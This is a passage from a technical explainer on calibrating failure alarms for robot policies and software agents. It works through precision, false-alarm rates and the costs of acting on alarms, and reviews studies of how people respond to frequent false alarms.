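where A is the number of alarms. The fleet has 585 alarms in 10,000 runs, and at most about 500 of them should be false, which leaves at least 85 real ones. The true number is 90. The formula falls slightly short because it allows for false alarms on the 100 runs that failed.

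The result is only a lower limit on failures, because the count leaves out any that the alarm missed.

Chance also affects the estimate of 85. Even if α is exactly 5%, the number of false alarms in 9,900 successful runs has a standard deviation of 22, so the estimate has a 95% margin of about 43 either way. An estimate of 85 would still be good evidence that some alarms were real.

But α is never known exactly, and the error this causes is much larger. All the month's runs face the same threshold, so if it is slightly too low, it is too low for every one of them. Bates and colleagues prove that the results of any two successful runs judged against the same n calibration runs have a correlation of 1/(n+2). For m successful runs, the standard deviation of the number of false alarms then becomes

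√( mα(1−α) × [1 + (m−1)/(n+2)] )

With 19 calibration runs, this standard deviation is 471 false alarms a month, so an excess of 85 could easily be due to chance. It falls to 216 with 99 runs and 72 with 999, but even 72 gives a margin of about 140 either way. The fleet would need roughly 3,300 successful calibration runs to shrink the margin to 85. An operator who has checked every run in an earlier month, and measured α on its 9,900 successes, would have a margin of about 60, provided that nothing has changed since.

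Drift in the false-alarm rate is harder to allow for, since a small rise can produce as many extra alarms as a set of real failures. If none of the 10,000 runs had failed but the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 5.85%, there would also have been 585 alarms. If the rate had fallen to 4% while the 100 failures still occurred, there would have been 486 alarms, fewer than the 500 expected from false alarms alone, and the formula would have given an estimate of zero failures.

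Suppose the number of alarms rises from 585 to 1,000. The robots may be failing far more often, in which case about half the alarms are real. Alternatively, a new lamp may have raised the false-alarm rate to 9.2%, in which case 9% of the alarms are real. Checking 20 alarms would usually show which has happened, because the operator would expect to find about ten real ones in the first case and about two in the second.

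### Checking alarms and checking silent runs

Precision is easy to measure in deployment because the operator only has to inspect the runs that raised an alarm. If the operator checks 100 of the fleet's 585 alarms and finds 15 real ones, precision is probably between 9% and 23%. Checking all 585 gives the month's precision exactly, without the formula. It also gives α almost exactly, because the operator can divide the 495 false alarms by the number of successful runs, which must be close to 9,900. But if the alarm stops the robot, the operator may never learn whether the run would have failed.

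Measuring the miss rate requires inspecting silent runs, those on which no alarm sounded. The fleet has 9,415 silent runs a month, of which 10 failed, so an inspector would have to check about 940 of them to find one miss. Suppose the inspector checks 300 at random and finds no failures. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of silent runs could still be failures, which is 94 a month. Since the alarm caught 90 failures, the miss rate could be as high as 51%.

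Checking 3,000 silent runs (those with no alarm) would find about three failures on average and take five times as much work as checking every alarm. If the inspector found three, the miss rate could still be as high as 21%. Checking only the silent runs with high scores would take less work, but it would miss failures that never raised the score.

A guarantee on the miss rate also needs runs labeled by whether they failed. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, bounded both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for a drone avoiding obstacles and an arm grasping objects. They ran each policy in many sample environments and recorded which runs failed.

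Farid and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the warning comes before it happens. Without such a rule, late alarms can make a detector look much better than it is. In one set of simulated tasks in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a simple timer would have flagged all the failures with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. In another set, the proposed monitor had flagged about 80% of failed runs by the time they ended, but only 48% by the time the quickest successful run would have finished. Its miss rate therefore rises from about 20% to 52% if alarms after that time are excluded.

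## Deciding whether acting on an alarm pays

A precision of 15% is not in itself a reason to ignore an alarm. The decision also depends on what a response saves when the alarm is real and what it costs when the alarm is false. Suppose for now that all failures are alike and harmless. Let G be the average saving from acting on a real alarm, compared with letting the run continue, and let C be the average cost of acting on a false one. Acting then pays when

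precision > C / (G + C)

Suppose that responding to a real alarm in the fleet saves 5 minutes that the robot would have spent on a failing attempt before timing out, and responding to a false one wastes 1 minute. The break-even precision is 1/6, or 16.7%, so the fleet's 15.4% is slightly too low. Over a month, responding to the 90 real alarms saves 450 minutes and responding to the 495 false ones wastes 495, a net loss of 45 minutes.

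The same comparison gives a break-even false-alarm rate, above which acting on alarms costs more than never acting:

α* = b(1 − β)G / [(1 − b)C]

For the fleet this is 4.5%, slightly below the realised 5%.

It is easier to make acting on an alarm worthwhile by reducing the time lost to each false alarm than by improving the detector. In the next table, G stays at 5 minutes and only the time lost to a false alarm changes.

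| Response to every alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed | Monthly result for the fleet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Look at a camera feed | 15 seconds | 4.8% | 326 minutes saved |
| Walk over to the robot | 1 minute | 16.7% | 45 minutes lost |
| Stop and restart the run | 5 minutes | 50% | 2,025 minutes lost |

These figures assume that people respond to the five-hundredth alarm as they did to the first, which is doubtful.

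A loss of 45 minutes is too small to show whether acting on the alarms saves time. With 100 failures in a month, the fleet's precision is uncertain between 13% and 18%, a range that includes the break-even point. A threshold set from only 19 successful runs adds a larger uncertainty, because it has a 41% chance of producing a realised false-alarm rate above 4.5%. If the miss rate stayed at 10%, the monthly result would range from a gain of about 420 minutes at the 5th percentile of the false-alarm rate to a loss of about 1,000 minutes at the 95th.

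### Setting the threshold from the costs

An operator who finds that acting doesn't pay can raise the threshold instead of switching the alarm off. The odds formula given earlier also works for a single score, if the likelihood ratio compares how common that score is among failed and successful runs. Acting pays when the resulting odds of failure exceed C/G. The alarm should therefore sound when

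likelihood ratio > (1 − b)C / (bG)

For the fleet, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/5, or 19.8. The alarm's ratio of 18 is lower, but it is an average over all alarms, including those whose scores barely cross the threshold. If higher scores are stronger evidence of failure, the alarms to remove are those with the lowest scores.

Suppose a higher threshold removes 297 of the false alarms and 20 of the real ones. The removed alarms had a likelihood ratio of only 6.7, below the 19.8 needed to break even. The remaining 70 real alarms save 350 minutes and the 198 false ones waste 198, so the same detector now saves a net 152 minutes a month. It misses 30 failures instead of 10, which is acceptable only because these failures are harmless.

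Choosing a fixed α implicitly assumes a failure rate and values for C and G. Suppose a score exactly at the 5% threshold has a likelihood ratio of 5. That threshold is best only if (1 − b)C/(bG) is also 5. If G is five times C, b would have to be 3.8%. At the fleet's failure rate of 1%, G would have to be about 20 times C, and at 0.1%, about 200 times. An operator who keeps the 5% target as the failure rate changes is therefore assuming a different ratio of G to C at each rate.

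An operator cannot tell from success-only calibration which assumption they have made, because the likelihood ratio depends on the scores of failed runs. Published tests use 5% by convention, and nobody derived it from the cost of stopping a robot.

### A test on simulated robots

*RESCUE*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, is the most direct test of whether acting on robot alarms is worthwhile. Ordinary logs record what happened after an alarm, but not what would have happened under a different response. The CSIRO researchers therefore saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps of a run, so they could restore any saved state and continue from there with or without an intervention.

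The experiments tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks. The data consist of 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 continuations, called branches. In all 3,000 checks, the restored run reproduced the recorded motion exactly.

Each branch either let the policy continue or first ran a fixed recovery script, in which the robot froze, released any object it was holding, drew back and then returned control to the policy. In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of the 66 failures contained a saved moment from which continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. With the script, 33 did. In 32 failures, nearly half, neither response reached that rate from any saved moment, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have had a good response to trigger.

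A run can still be stopped and restarted when rescue is impossible. *RESCUE* evaluates this response with a formula instead of branches. The formula measures all penalties in units of one reset and sets the penalty per step so that a typical successful run totals 0.1.

Consider a run that would have failed. Without an alarm it continues until its time limit, and then the robot needs a reset and a new attempt. With an alarm it stops sooner, but the reset and the new attempt are still necessary. The saving is only the time between the alarm and the time limit:

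G = cost per step × (time limit − alarm step)

Now consider a run that would have succeeded. A false alarm adds an unnecessary reset, saves the remaining steps of the interrupted run, and requires the task to be done again from the start:

C = 1 − cost per step × (natural end − alarm step) + cost of completing a task

At break-even, acting on alarms and never acting cost the same, so the last term can be the cost of completing a task without intervention. Putting G and C into the formula for α* gives the break-even rate in *RESCUE*. The table lists the inputs for OpenVLA-OFT with the progress monitor described earlier.

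| Input | Value |
|---|---:|
| Failure rate, b | 13.72% |
| Detection rate, 1 − β | 87.9% |
| Time limit, at which every failed run ended | step 220 |
| Mean alarm step on failed runs | 133.0 |
| Mean alarm step on falsely stopped runs | 61.9 |
| Mean natural end of those runs | step 116.0 |
| Cost per step (0.1 / 97) | 0.00103 resets |
| Cost of completing a task without intervening | 0.2972 resets |

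The calculation is then:

G = 0.00103 × (220 − 133.0) = 0.0897

C = 1 − 0.00103 × (116.0 − 61.9) + 0.2972 = 1.2414

α* = (0.1372 × 0.879 × 0.0897) / (0.8628 × 1.2414) = 1.01%

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, seven times the break-even rate. If a reset takes ten minutes, acting on a real alarm saves 54 seconds and acting on a false one wastes over 12 minutes. In 1,000 runs, about 121 real alarms would save 108 minutes and 63 false ones would waste 777. Measured in resets, acting on the alarms added 0.0835 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14) to the time per completed task, a 28% increase over the 0.2972 needed without them.

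About 66% of these alarms were real, compared with 15% in the fleet. But with these costs, 93% would have to be real to break even, so acting on them loses far more than it saves. For π0.5, the false-alarm rate was 7.04%, and it would have had to be 0.45% to break even.

### How good a detector would have to be

Even if a detector caught every failure at the first step, acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 2.8–3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% for π0.5. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms sound and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted. A 5% false-alarm target is therefore too loose for this response.

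The limit is much stricter when failures are rarer. At the fleet's failure rate of 1% and detection rate of 90%, the same costs and alarm times give a break-even rate of about 0.08%. Guaranteeing that rate would take roughly 1,300 successful calibration runs.

*RESCUE* also applied five of the usual measures of detection quality and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the results favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 cases. On cost, however, no monitor was shown to beat never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. In five of them, the monitor beat an alarm that sounded at random equally often, but a deliberately reversed monitor also did so in all four of its tests, so beating random alarms is weak evidence that a monitor is worth having. The 15 combinations overlap, so the counts describe these tests and are not 15 independent findings.

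Part of the disagreement comes from run length. As in the earlier timer example, a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers compared scores only from the early part of each run, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A timer that stopped every run at step 168 added 0.0038 resets per completed task, far less than the monitor did, and the interval for that increase included zero.

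The monitors lost money for different reasons. The progress monitor raised alarms late, when little time could still be saved. A monitor that used the policy's internal signals ranked runs well, but its false-alarm rate on new tasks averaged 26.5%, compared with the 5% the researchers had set. A third monitor, which measured disagreement among the policy's possible actions, had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3% but still showed a small estimated loss.

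Choosing thresholds to minimise cost did not clearly help either. In five of eight configurations, the threshold chosen on the validation data raised no alarms on the test data. The best of the other three appeared to save 0.0058 resets per task, but the interval for that saving included zero.

Acting on alarms did better where failures were common. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by disturbing its movements, acting on alarms from the monitor that reads internal signals did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest saving, 0.043 resets per task, came where 34% of runs failed. None of these gains led to a favourable verdict among the 15, which were based on intervals that account for runs of the same task having similar results.

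Triggering the gentler recovery script instead of a reset also cut the added cost of alarms, by a factor of between 3 and 13. On the two main tests, this still did not establish that acting on alarms cost less than never intervening. The script can also do harm. In the two weakened settings, fewer failures had a promising moment with the script than when the policy continued, 43 instead of 50 in one and 41 instead of 51 in the other.

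These results come only from simulation, with two policies and ten underlying tasks. Every failure was a timeout, so stopping early could save time but could not prevent damage. Any damage avoided would add to G, and a separate harm term for dangerous failures could reverse the conclusion. The researchers also chose the costs themselves. Acting on alarms still produced a loss on OpenVLA-OFT when they valued a typical successful run at anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, though at 0.5 the break-even rate rises to about 4%. If an operator can resume a wrongly stopped run without a reset, C is much smaller and the calculation needs to be redone.

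### When acting spoils good runs

Responding to a false alarm can waste time or, worse, make a good run fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied this in software agents. A smaller model, the critic, predicted whether the agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

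Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the critic. Let p be the failure rate without it, which is b in the fleet. Let r be the share of failed tasks that succeed with the critic, and d the share of successful tasks that fail with it. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so intervention helps only when

p > d / (r + d)

The break-even rule also applies when counting completed tasks instead of minutes. In one set of 100 questions, an agent using the model Qwen-3-8B failed 42 on its own. With the critic, 7 of those 42 succeeded but 11 of the other 58 failed, a net loss of four. That makes r 17% and d 19%, so intervention would have helped only if the agent's failure rate had been above 53%.

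The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 across all agents, but the undo response still lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success from 64% to 38% on questions that require combining several documents. MiniMax-M2.1 often kept revising until it ran out of steps, and the share of questions it never answered rose from 3% to 46%. With GLM-4.7, the same response left success unchanged at 70%.

The critic also raised many false alarms. In the run of 100 questions with Qwen-3-8B, it intervened at least three times on 78 questions. Only 42 would have failed without intervention, so the critic repeatedly interrupted the agent on at least 36 of the 58 questions it would have got right.

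Better prediction alone would have brought modest gains. When Vasudev and colleagues intervened only on questions that the agent would otherwise have failed, success rose by 4 to 8 percentage points, so intervening turned between 11% and 18% of those failures into successes.

Intervention did help on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where the agents usually failed. In a 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, and the failure rate was 89%, above the required 82%. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding a warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction, because the test could not reliably detect an effect that small.

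The values of r and d also partly reflect chance. An agent that succeeds on a tenth of its tasks may fail many of those same tasks on a second attempt even without a critic, so a d of 56% probably overstates the harm the critic did. Running each task several times without intervention would show how often outcomes change by chance.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibration Is Not Control* that a failure score alone is not enough to choose a response. They restored saved moments from software agents' runs on ALFWorld and tried each available action. Among moments with a failure score above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, so no threshold on the score could separate the failures worth rescuing from those better abandoned.

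They then trained a controller on the results of intervening rather than on failure alone. On 300 new tasks, handovers to a stronger model fell from 48% to 35% of cases, and the success rate rose from 37% to 45%. This training needs examples of failures and rescue attempts, which success-only calibration does not provide.

### What carries over to robots

The same inequality applies to robots, but with different values of r and d. A robot cannot undo a spill the way a computer can exactly undo an agent's last action. However, an ordinary robot policy has no written answer that a warning could lead it to abandon.

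Success-only calibration offers some protection that the critic lacked. If the response acts only after an alarm, it can spoil only good runs on which the alarm sounds, so d cannot exceed the false-alarm rate. The calibration does not similarly limit r, because r depends on how many failures the alarm catches and how many of those the response can rescue.

In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a simulated kitchen robot. They set the alarm threshold from successful runs with a 5% target, but they also used failures to train the score. When the alarm sounds, the policy replans the rest of its current movement while the robot keeps moving. The table compares their results on undisturbed runs with the two examples from software agents.

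| Test | Failure rate | Failures rescued, r | Successes spoiled, d | Failure rate needed | Change in success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, Qwen-3-8B (Vasudev and colleagues) | 42% | 17% | 19% | 53% | −4 points |
| Household pilot, Qwen-3-8B (Vasudev and colleagues) | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% | +4.7 points |
| Kitchen robot (Liu and colleagues) | 39% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 11% | +7.5 points |

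The robot's response spoiled few runs, so it was worthwhile at a much lower failure rate than the critic's interventions were. But Liu and colleagues also tested the robot under harmless disturbances, such as slight camera shake, where only 2.6% of runs failed without intervention. There, acting on alarms lowered success from 97.4% to 96.5%. False alarms occurred in 6.5% of good runs, and replanning spoiled nearly one in five of those, or 1.2% of all good runs.

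At the fleet's failure rate, a response with these effects would lose more runs than it saved. Rescuing 21.6% of 100 failures would save about 22 runs a month. Spoiling 1.2% of 9,900 successes would lose 119, and spoiling 2.7% would lose 267.

Recovery tests that contain only troubled runs leave out most of the harm false alarms do. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started a simulated robot in situations where something had already gone wrong. The policy π0.5 completed 64.4% of the tasks without help and 77.0% when a monitor moved the simulation back 30 steps at its first alarm. The test included no ordinary good runs for a false alarm to interrupt, and a physical robot cannot rewind its surroundings.

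*RoboMonitor* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from a real robot packing reels. There were 18 failures in 40 trials, of which the monitor caught 15 and the robot recovered from 13. No false alarm triggered a recovery. However, failures were common in this test, and even 40 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 7% per trial.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment, with and without intervention. That is too few to measure r for the fleet, since 50 runs have a 60% chance of containing no failures. The harm to good runs is easier to measure, because the operator can deliberately trigger the response during good runs. If 300 such trials spoil none, the response probably spoils fewer than 1% of the good runs it interrupts. The fleet's 495 false alarms would then ruin at most about five runs a month, so the response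 would increase the number of completed runs if it rescued more than five of the 90 failures it catches. Runs that set off the alarm may be more fragile than randomly chosen runs, so some trials should use good runs with unusually high scores.

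## How people respond when most alarms are false

The calculations in the previous section assumed that every alarm gets a response. An automatic response can guarantee this, at the costs described there. When a person has to respond, a detected failure can still become a missed one, because the person may ignore the alarm or react too late. If q is the share of real alarms that someone acts on in time, then

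effective detection rate = (1 − β) × q

The fleet's alarm sounds on 90 of 100 failures. Suppose the supervisors cannot tell real alarms from false ones and answer only 15.4% of all alarms, matching the share that are real. They then answer 90 of the 585 alarms, about 14 of them real. The effective detection rate falls from 90% to about 14%, because nobody acts on the other 76 or so detected failures.

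Some laboratory experiments have found response rates this low. Others, in which people could check whether an alarm was real, found much higher ones.

### Compliance and reliance

People depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds, called compliance, and by relaxing when it is silent, called reliance. Meyer (2001) suggested this distinction in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, after an experiment in which people adjusted only partly to how trustworthy a warning was and never entirely stopped responding to worthless ones. False alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, although some later experiments found that false alarms can reduce both.

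Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied student pilots who did a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alerting system produced as many false alerts as misses, and in another it produced four false alerts for every miss. With more false alerts, the pilots complied with the alerts less but steered better, probably because they could trust that no alert meant no danger and keep their eyes on the steering. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that the extra false alerts were worthwhile. But over 70% of the alerts were real even in the second experiment, because more than half of the passing aircraft were on a collision course.

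When an alarm is calibrated only on successful runs, supervisors may ignore many of its alerts (low compliance) but trust its silence (high reliance). They see false alarms every day but may learn of a miss only when someone finds the damage. Since 99.9% of the fleet's runs without an alarm succeed, supervisors have little reason to keep watching. Suppose that before the alarm was installed, they noticed 30 of the 100 failures by watching the robots. If they now wait for the alarm and answer it 15.4% of the time, they catch only 14.

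### Experiments in which people could not check

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that is often false. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how response time depends on precision. Participants did a tracking task while responding to warnings, with bonuses and penalties based on their tracking accuracy and response speed. They responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low precision, response times fell into a quick cluster and a slow one.

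Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that most responses were quick when precision was 39% or higher and slow when it was 25%, the lowest value tested. The fleet's precision is lower still, at 15.4%. Getty and colleagues found that the participants' strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer, so responding slowly was a reasonable choice.

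In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms while they worked on another task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none. Making the alarm more urgent or the other task harder changed response rates only modestly.

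Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. In the fleet, it would lead to the right decision on 74% of alarms, compared with 85% for ignoring every alarm. If missing a failure is enough worse than responding to a false alarm, it is best to respond to every alarm.

Manzey and colleagues found a similar average but large differences between people. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students in a simulated chemical plant did sums while deciding whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged. In every condition, the alarm flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied its precision from 10% to 90% by changing only how many containers were faulty.

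At 10% precision, the students answered about 16% of alarms in the second half of the experiment, close to the figure in the fleet illustration. At 70% and 90%, they answered nearly all. Responses varied among the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less: 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost every one. A fleet's effective detection rate could therefore depend heavily on who is on duty.

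The detector's error rates stayed the same throughout this experiment, so people can stop answering an alarm simply because failures have become rarer. If the fleet's failures halved, precision would fall to 8.3%, and supervisors who answered only that share of alarms would lower the effective detection rate to about 7%. Fewer failures would still go unanswered, 46 instead of 86.

An operator also needs to know how supervisors respond to alarms before choosing a threshold. The stricter threshold in the previous section caught 70 failures instead of 90 but raised precision to 26%. If supervisors answered a share of alarms equal to the precision, they would answer about 18 real alarms at the stricter threshold and 14 at the original one. If they answered every alarm, they would catch more failures at the original threshold.

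### When people can check an alarm

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check each alarm against data that were always correct. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do the sums. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, students checked most of them, and they made the right decision on 98%.

Checking took time away from the other task. In the groups where at most half the alarms were real, students completed an average of 61 sums, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In the third experiment, making each check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly.

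Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, students had two tasks besides the alarm, and at 10% precision they again ignored many alarms. Three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90% of alarms. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

A robot supervisor can similarly check an alarm against a camera feed, but this is less reliable because a run that is about to fail may still look normal. Checks in the experiment took eight seconds, and a robot can drop an object in less time than that, so some robots would have to pause while the supervisor looked.

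*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested people's judgement at a precision close to the fleet's. The 52 participants, recruited at a university, played junior security analysts. They reviewed alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time, and decided which to pass to a senior colleague. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, while the other saw 7 real and 43 false, a precision of 14%. The study's "false alarm rates" of 50% and 86% are the shares of alarms that were false, so they can't be compared with α.

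| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to review all the alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the share of real alarms passed on was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a harmful effect. The average share fell from 78% to 69%, although the median did not fall, and each person in the second group had only seven real alarms to find.

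Most of the drop from 80% to 33% follows from the base rate rather than from worse judgement. The first group's figures imply that its members passed on about 21% of the false alarms they saw. If the second group had done the same, it would have passed on about nine false alarms for every six real ones, a precision of 40%. The average share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups, at 75% and 76%.

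If the fleet's supervisors reviewed alarms as the second group did, the results would differ greatly from those of matching. The calculation is rough because it combines medians.

| Supervisors' behaviour | Real alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Effective detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer every alarm | 90 | 495 | 90% |
| Review each alarm as the second group did | 77 | 141 | 77% |
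| Match the share of real alarms, without checking | 14 | 76 | 14% |

At that group's average of 21 seconds per alarm, reviewing all 585 would take about three and a half hours a month. But the participants had nothing else to do, and their session lasted about an hour. A supervisor with other work might review the alarms less carefully after several months.

Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm when they cannot check whether it is real and a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Their example is airline pilots, who must follow the instructions of their collision-avoidance system.

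### Air traffic controllers

The best evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may soon come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts at five facilities and classed 47% of the alerts as false. They found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and did not fail to respond more often.

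*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) reports that 45% of 495 alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Facilities with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but the researchers found no sign that the unanswered alerts were true.

Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They are trained to watch the traffic and can see many conflicts developing, so the alert is only part of their evidence. In the laboratory experiments where participants could not check the alarms, the alarm was their only evidence. A supervisor who watches one robot closely is in a similar position to a controller, but one who looks up from other work only when an alarm sounds is not. Even controllers relied more on the alert when a conflict was hard to picture, but they complied with it less.

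Precision was also much higher in the field study than in the fleet. If 28% to 58% of alerts were false, 42% to 72% were true. That is above the 39% at which Getty and colleagues' participants still responded quickly, so the two results are compatible. The field study therefore does not show how controllers would respond if 15% of alerts were true.

In some air traffic control systems, most alerts are unnecessary or false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings and 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres were unnecessary. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so the figures cannot show whether controllers ignored warnings that mattered. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315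 conflict alerts from a West African control system and judged 313 false.

### People supervising robots

A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varied the precision of a robot's alarm and counted how many real alarms people ignored. In the closest study, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels it gave to objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules (for instance, when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds) and one with alerts from a trained network.

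The network raised an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rules. People intervened and the robot then made progress after 63% of the network's alerts and 47% of the fixed rules' alerts. With the network's alerts, the robot explored more ground and people reported less workload. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

The 47% and 63% do not measure precision, because even a correct alert could fail if it went unanswered or prompted unhelpful guidance. Jiang and colleagues also trained the network on records of past human interventions, which success-only calibration does not use. Participants said that alerts helped most when they were busy with the other task, but Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored more alarms at such times.

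Experience may also affect how people respond. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot without any alarm and stepped in when they thought it needed help. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. An experienced supervisor might also wait after an alarm, which could avoid some needless interventions but would be too slow for a failure that develops in seconds.

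*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) measured how quickly pairs of people resolved a nursing robot's failures, but those times do not show how they would respond to an alarm that is usually false.

An operator can measure q by recording, for each alarm, whether the failure was real, whether a supervisor responded and how long the response took. If supervisors acted in time on 63 of a month's 90 real alarms, q would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With the assumed 10% miss rate, the effective detection rate would be 63%.

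## Raising precision without failure data

If supervisors ignore the alarm because it is usually wrong, the operator can raise its precision in several ways using only successful runs. Nearly all of these methods also silence some correct alarms, and the operator cannot tell how many from successful runs alone.

### A stricter threshold

The simplest change is to lower the false-alarm rate. Solving the precision formula for α gives the highest rate that still allows a target precision P:

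α = b(1 − β)(1 − P) / [(1 − b)P]

Because n successful runs cannot support a bound below 1/(n+1), the calibration set must satisfy

n ≥ 1/α − 1 = (1 − b)P / [b(1 − β)(1 − P)] − 1

The next table gives the minimum number of successful runs if the miss rate stayed at 10%.

| Failure rate | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 21 | 189 |
| 1% | 109 | 989 |
| 0.1% | 1,109 | 9,989 |

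The fleet produces about 330 successes a day, so it could collect 109 in eight hours, although someone has to confirm that each run succeeded. Collecting enough successes is harder before deployment, or when every change of lighting or parts requires a new calibration set.

With a calibration set of the minimum size, the actual false-alarm rate has a more than one in three chance of exceeding its target, as in the earlier example with 19 runs. To be 95% confident of staying below the rate that gives 50% precision, the fleet would need 329 successes instead of 109. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* reduces the influence of individual runs by setting a threshold on each of 32 random halves of the calibration set and averaging the thresholds. The counting argument behind the guarantee does not strictly apply to an averaged threshold.

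Raising the threshold pushes the miss rate above 10%, because every failed run whose peak lies between the old threshold and the new one becomes a miss. To see how large the increase might be, suppose that the peaks of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 10% miss rate.

| Precision | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Successes needed |
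|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 19 |
| 50% | 0.69% | 68 | 68 | about 145 |
| 90% | 0.037% | 33 | 4 | about 2,700 |

Under this assumption, reaching 50% precision would mean missing a third of the fleet's failures, and reaching 90% would mean missing two-thirds. Real scores may give better or worse results. The earlier cost example assumed 30 misses at a 2% false-alarm rate, but the bell curves would give 19 misses at that rate.

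A stricter threshold also delays the alarms that remain, since a rising score takes longer to reach it. *FailureSpot* (2026), another detector with a threshold set from successful runs, plots accuracy against alarm time at each level of α, which shows both effects.

### Requiring two signals to agree

A second detector can remove false alarms with a smaller increase in misses. Suppose the fleet's operators add another detector with the same error rates and act only when both raise an alarm. If the detectors' errors are independent, both raise an alarm on 0.25% of good runs and 81% of failures. The operators then get 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones a month, a precision of 77%, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 19%.

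If the two detectors always sound on the same runs, the second one adds nothing. Most pairs will partly overlap, because two detectors that use the same camera can both react to the same glare. If the second detector sounded on 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%, about 149 false alarms would remain and precision would be 35%.

An operator can measure this overlap on good runs alone by counting how often both detectors raise an alarm on the same run. The overlap on failures is unknown but bounded. If each detector catches 90 of 100 failures, at least 80 are caught by both, so an alarm that requires both detectors misses between 10% and 20% of failures. These bounds depend on each detector's 10% miss rate, which is an assumption.

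Two thresholds set separately at 5% may be stricter than necessary. An operator can instead put both scores on a common scale, take the smaller of the two at each moment and calibrate its peak as a single score. The chosen α then applies to the pair, so each detector can be more sensitive. If the detectors were independent and their scores followed the same bell curves, each could have a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. Together they would reach 50% precision while missing about 10% of failures, compared with 32% for one detector. Agia also suggests that more sophisticated combinations might improve detection.

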